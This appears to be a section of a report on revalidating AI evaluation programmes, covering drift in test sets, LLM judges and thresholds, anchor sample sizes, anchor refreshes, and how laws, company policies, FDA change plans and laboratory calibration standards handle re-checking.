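A team can revalidate part of its programme on fixed dates, or whenever something happens that could have changed a score. Most programmes need both kinds of check, because each catches changes the other misses.

Checks scheduled by the calendar can come too late. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that read mammograms for breast screening. The share of women the AI flagged for further tests tripled after a minor update to the scanner's software, although nobody had changed the AI. If the update had come in February, a yearly check in January would have caught the problem eleven months later. A check after every scanner update would have caught it quickly, provided somebody told the AI team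 about the update.

Changes often go unreported because users don't announce new habits and vendors sometimes replace a model silently. Calendar checks limit how long such changes go unnoticed. If a change happens on a random date and each check has an 80% chance of detecting it, the average delay before detection is three quarters of the interval between checks. Waiting for the next check takes half an interval on average, and the chance of a miss adds another quarter. The average delay is therefore nine months with yearly checks and about three weeks with monthly ones.

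Long intervals also leave more decisions to revisit when a judge fails its check, because every release approved since the last successful check is in doubt. A team that ships weekly might have to re-score 52 releases after a failed yearly check, compared with four or five after a failed monthly one. But teams that check too often can become careless, which is the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for doubling its testing interval.

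### Separate clocks

The dataset, judge and threshold change at different speeds and take different amounts of work to check. A vendor can replace a hosted judge overnight, but re-scoring a few hundred anchors takes little time or money. The dataset becomes outdated more slowly, as users' requests usually shift over months, but updating it takes more work because new test items need new reference answers. A threshold changes only when people make a decision, so the best time to check it is just after one.

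A single annual review would therefore be too slow for the judge, and it would encourage the team to replace everything at once.

The right response also depends on what changed. tairc's *Version Drift* suggests full regression testing after a provider updates a model, recalculating old results after someone fixes a scoring bug, and writing new test cases when the users change.

The table below gives one possible schedule. The intervals are illustrative, since no study supports these particular figures.

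| Part | Check | Events that trigger it | Longest interval | Who decides | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | Compare its mix with recent logs, and have people verify a sample of reference answers | A new feature or user group, a suspected leak, or scores near the ceiling | Three months for the mix, a year for the answers | The test set's owner and a subject expert | Reweight or refresh the set, and run reference releases on both versions |
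| Judge | Re-score the anchors | A new model, prompt or host, or a new kind of answer | One month if a vendor hosts it, three if the team does | Someone who isn't responsible for shipping the release | Suspend approvals that rely on the judge, then recalibrate or replace it and re-score stored answers |
| Threshold | Apply the current rule to old releases near the boundary, and review all exceptions | A new exception, a new safeguard, or a change in which results count | One year | People who haven't seen the next release's score | Restore the old rule, and reconsider releases that passed under the looser one |

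### A new release needs new scores

The system under test needs its own revalidation rule, because people often quote a model's safety scores after a newer version has replaced it. Fan, Li and colleagues tested whether such scores carry over to newer versions in *The Moving Target* (2026). They took three successive versions from each of four lines of open-weight chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). All 12 models answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and unnecessary refusals. With three wordings of each prompt, this made 180 evaluations.

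Scores moved by 8.0 points on average between one version and the next. Chance alone moved scores by 2.2 points in Fan and colleagues' simulation of models whose accuracy never changed. The newer version did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons, so a team couldn't assume that a new version would score at least as well as the old one.

The time between versions was a poor guide to how far the scores moved. These averages over the five benchmarks come from the published scores:

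| Versions | Months apart | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B to Yi 1.5 6B | 6 | 8.2 |
| Yi 1.5 6B to Yi 1.5 9B | 0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 to 2 | 4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 3 | 11.7 |
| Mistral 0.1 to 0.2 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 1 to 2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| Gemma 2 to 3 | 9 | 9.8 |

The two Yi 1.5 models, released together in different sizes, differ more in score than Mistral versions released five months apart. A rule to retest every six months would have let a team reuse the previous model's scores at most of these steps. Fan and colleagues instead recommend retesting after any change to a model's weights, size, training recipe, chat template or tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces), and decline to recommend an interval in months.

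The eight-point figure is specific to this experiment, which used compressed models of at most 12 billion parameters and non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks. Some of the change in scores may also have come from the harness, which cut answers off after 64 tokens. One of the three prompts asked the model to reason first, and the harness took the last option letter as its answer, so a model that reasoned at greater length might have been cut off before it answered. This could partly explain why Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% between versions 2 and 2.5. The advice to retest holds either way, because the old score was wrong for the new model under the same test.

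### How many anchors does a judge check need?

A judge that has changed can easily pass a check that uses too few anchors. Suppose a team has the judge re-score its anchors and subtracts each anchor's old score from its new score. Let σ be the standard deviation of these changes, and δ the smallest average shift the team wants to detect. With n anchors, the average change has a standard error of σ/√n.

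For an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors. The significance test accounts for 1.96 of these, and the other 0.84 raises the chance of detection from 50% to 80%. Solving for n gives

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

If scores run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the team needs:

| Shift to detect | Anchors |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 |
| 0.05 | 196 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 |

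Halving the shift to be detected quadruples the number of anchors needed. The smallest shift worth detecting depends on how close releases come to the threshold. If they usually pass by 0.10, a judge that has become more lenient by 0.05 will rarely change a verdict. If they usually pass by 0.02, a check with 196 anchors can miss a shift large enough to change the verdict.

The team has to estimate σ. Running an unchanged judge twice gives only a lower limit, because a real update raises some answers' scores and lowers others', which widens the spread. If σ is 0.35, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 384 anchors instead of 196.

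Frequent checks also need more anchors. If a judge never changes, 12 independent checks a year at the 5% level have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 12 brings that chance back to about 5%, but raises the requirement from 196 anchors to about 344. The betting process described earlier also controls false alarms under repeated checking.

Scoring each anchor repeatedly can reduce the number of anchors needed. If half the variance in the paired changes comes from the judge's inconsistency, averaging four runs before and four after reduces the number from 196 to about 123. Repeated scoring reduces only this noise, so a team that relies on separate results for code and for essays still needs enough anchors for each.

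### Saving on human scores

Human scores are usually the expensive part. If three people grade each anchor and take five minutes each, 196 anchors take 49 hours and 1,225 take 306 hours. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, that comes to about $2,000 and $12,000. Doctors or lawyers would cost several times as much.

Much of this expense is avoidable, because detecting a change in the judge doesn't require human scores at all. The human score for an answer is frozen, so it cancels out of the comparison:

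(new judge − human) − (old judge − human) = new judge − old judge

Re-scoring any stored answer can therefore help show that the judge has changed, but a team needs human scores to tell whether the judge agrees with people more or less than before. A team could re-score 1,225 stored answers, only 200 of them with human scores, and pay for 50 hours of human grading instead of 306.

### Refreshing anchors without losing the standard

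Anchors go out of date as systems start to give new kinds of answers. A team can replace them and still link the new human scores to the old ones if it keeps an overlap:

1. Collect new answers from current use.
2. Mix in a random sample of the old anchors, with their scores hidden.
3. Have the current graders score everything.
4. Compare their scores for the old anchors with the frozen ones.
5. Have the current judge score both sets before retiring any anchors.

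Suppose the judge used to score answers 0.02 higher than human graders did, and scores the new answers 0.06 higher. The current graders also score 200 of the old anchors, and their average is 0.04 below the frozen scores. The graders have become stricter, and this explains the whole increase in the gap, so there is no sign that the judge has become more lenient. The team can retrain the graders or add 0.04 to their scores for the new anchors. Adding 0.04 assumes that the graders are equally strict with old and new kinds of answers.

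If the standard deviation of the changes in grading is 0.25, an overlap of 200 answers gives an estimate of the graders' shift with a standard error of about 0.018. That is adequate for one refresh, but the errors build up if the team links each new set only to the last. After four refreshes the standard error is about 0.035, and a small bias in the same direction each time would add up faster than this random error.

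Keeping a permanent core of perhaps 200 anchors avoids this. The graders score the core at every refresh, so the team can compare today's standard directly with the original one. The core will become dated, but that doesn't matter much because the newer anchors cover current use. Each refresh takes 50 hours of grading, which is a good reason not to refresh more often than necessary.

### What existing rules cover

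Existing rules for AI developers mostly concern the systems and the thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 companies described how they would update their policies, and nine said when or how often they would test their models.

Three sets of rules for large developers are especially relevant. California's *SB 53* (2025) is a law. The EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice, whose safety chapter is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to companies that choose to sign it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the company's own commitments.

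Two older fields offer more detailed precedents. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers AI in medical devices, and ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

| Rules | Longest interval | Test set | Judge | Threshold | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | One year, for the company's framework | No | No | Yes, but the company chooses it | Each new or substantially modified model |
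| EU Code | One year, for the framework | General scientific standards only | General scientific standards only | Yes, and it must be measurable | Throughout the model's life |
| Anthropic's policy | Six months, for risk reports | No specific check | No specific check | Whether models have crossed it | Yes |
| FDA change plans | None, though the manufacturer states how often it expects to update | Yes | Partly, through the reference standard | Yes, set in advance | Each planned change |
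| ISO/IEC 17025, equipment rules | Set by the laboratory | No | Yes, by analogy | No | No |

### California

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, how it assesses models against them and what prompts it to update the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

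This creates part of the register of threshold changes that a programme needs, with a date and a stated reason for each. But the developer still chooses the threshold, and its framework also defines when a modified model needs new disclosures. The 30 days also leave a gap, because a company could relax a threshold, release a model under the relaxed threshold and explain the change weeks later. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the company would have to publish summaries of the model's risk assessments by the release date.

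California also requires these developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Anyone who redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. That could help a later investigator, but the law doesn't require the developer to keep model answers or old judges, so the investigator might be unable to repeat the scoring.

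### The EU Code

Signatories to the EU Code must assess their framework at least every 12 months, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. They must do so sooner if there is doubt about whether the framework is adequate or whether the company is following it, though the company may be the first to know that such doubt exists.

The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A company therefore can't keep a scale once its model has reached every tier, but it could still measure the tiers with a saturated test.

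The Code describes model evaluations as integral to a model's entire lifecycle, which obliges companies to keep testing the model but not to revalidate the tests. A sample framework that METR (2025) built on the Code comes closer to requiring revalidation. It calls for evaluations to meet scientific standards for validity and reproducibility, and it has sections for assessment triggers and a changelog. A careful company could take validity to include regular checks on its judge. However, the 12-month deadline applies to the framework, so a company could meet it without re-scoring any anchors.

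### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are due every three to six months rather than with each release. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could go about seven months without a full report, although it would have a system card.

Anthropic must produce a separate analysis before its next report if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also produce one, and publish it within 30 days, if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models did. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own assessment of the model, so a drifting test could also delay the analysis.

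Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each report. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves these changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the conclusions were right. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

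Anthropic promises to publish policy changes by the day they take effect, which is stricter than the 30 days that California's SB 53 allows. It handles the law's specific definitions and thresholds in separate compliance documents, so the legal duty to justify changes may not apply to every policy change.

### Medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation before making a significant change to a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get specific changes approved in advance. The plan lists each change, the tests the changed device must pass and the acceptance criteria. If the device passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application.

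In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to keep test data separate from development data. They should also explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results reflect current patients and care. The FDA also asks whether the reference standard, the process used to decide the right answer for each case, is the best available. If the acceptance criteria differ from those in the original tests, the manufacturer has to justify the difference.

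One FDA rule limits the slow decline that can come from comparing each release only with the last. Many devices reach the market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. A changed version can become the new baseline only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

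A manufacturer that departs significantly from its plan will probably need a new application, and selling the device anyway can be illegal. An AI programme could write a similar plan for its own tests. For example, the plan might allow a new judge version without further approval if it passes the audit for judge replacements and shifts the average anchor score by less than 0.02.

The main weakness is that a plan governs changes the manufacturer intends to make, while the scanner update in the mammography case came from outside. A plan can include monitoring of real use, but the FDA asks for this only where applicable and sets no maximum age for test data.

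### Laboratory calibration

Laboratories have long had to deal with instruments that drift. ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to calibrate measuring equipment if errors would affect the validity of results. ANSI's *In-House Calibrations Accredited Testing Labs* explains that they also need a calibration programme with a defined period of validity and must keep records. *6.4 Equipment* also requires them to review the programme and adjust it as necessary.

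Laboratories run quicker intermediate checks between calibrations. Anastasopoulos says in *Intermediate Checks* that their frequency should depend on risk, including how stable the equipment is and how heavily the laboratory uses it. A team could check a judge at the same two levels. For example, it might re-score a few dozen anchors each week to catch large shifts, and run a full check with new human grading once a year.

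The period of validity is the most useful idea to borrow, because it gives a missed check a consequence. If a judge's last check expires after a month, the team can't approve a release until it repeats the check.

When a laboratory lacks data, NIST's *GMP 11 Calibration Intervals* (2019), guidance from the US measurement institute, lets its technical manager set initial intervals and adjust them as evidence accumulates. A rule to calibrate "as needed" is not acceptable on its own. In NIST's example of an acceptable rule, the laboratory calibrates every year and can extend the interval to at most five years if its records show that the equipment is stable.

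This approach suits a judge that the team runs on its own machines, where a year of stable results is good evidence about the next few months. It suits a hosted judge less well, because a vendor can switch models the day after a perfect check, while a laboratory balance usually drifts gradually and leaves a trend in the records. A team should be slow to extend the interval for a hosted judge, however good its record.

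The comparison with laboratories also fails because AI judges have a different kind of reference. A laboratory can check its balance against a standard weight and send that weight to another laboratory for calibration. The reference for an AI judge is a set of human opinions about what counts as a good answer, and those opinions can change too.
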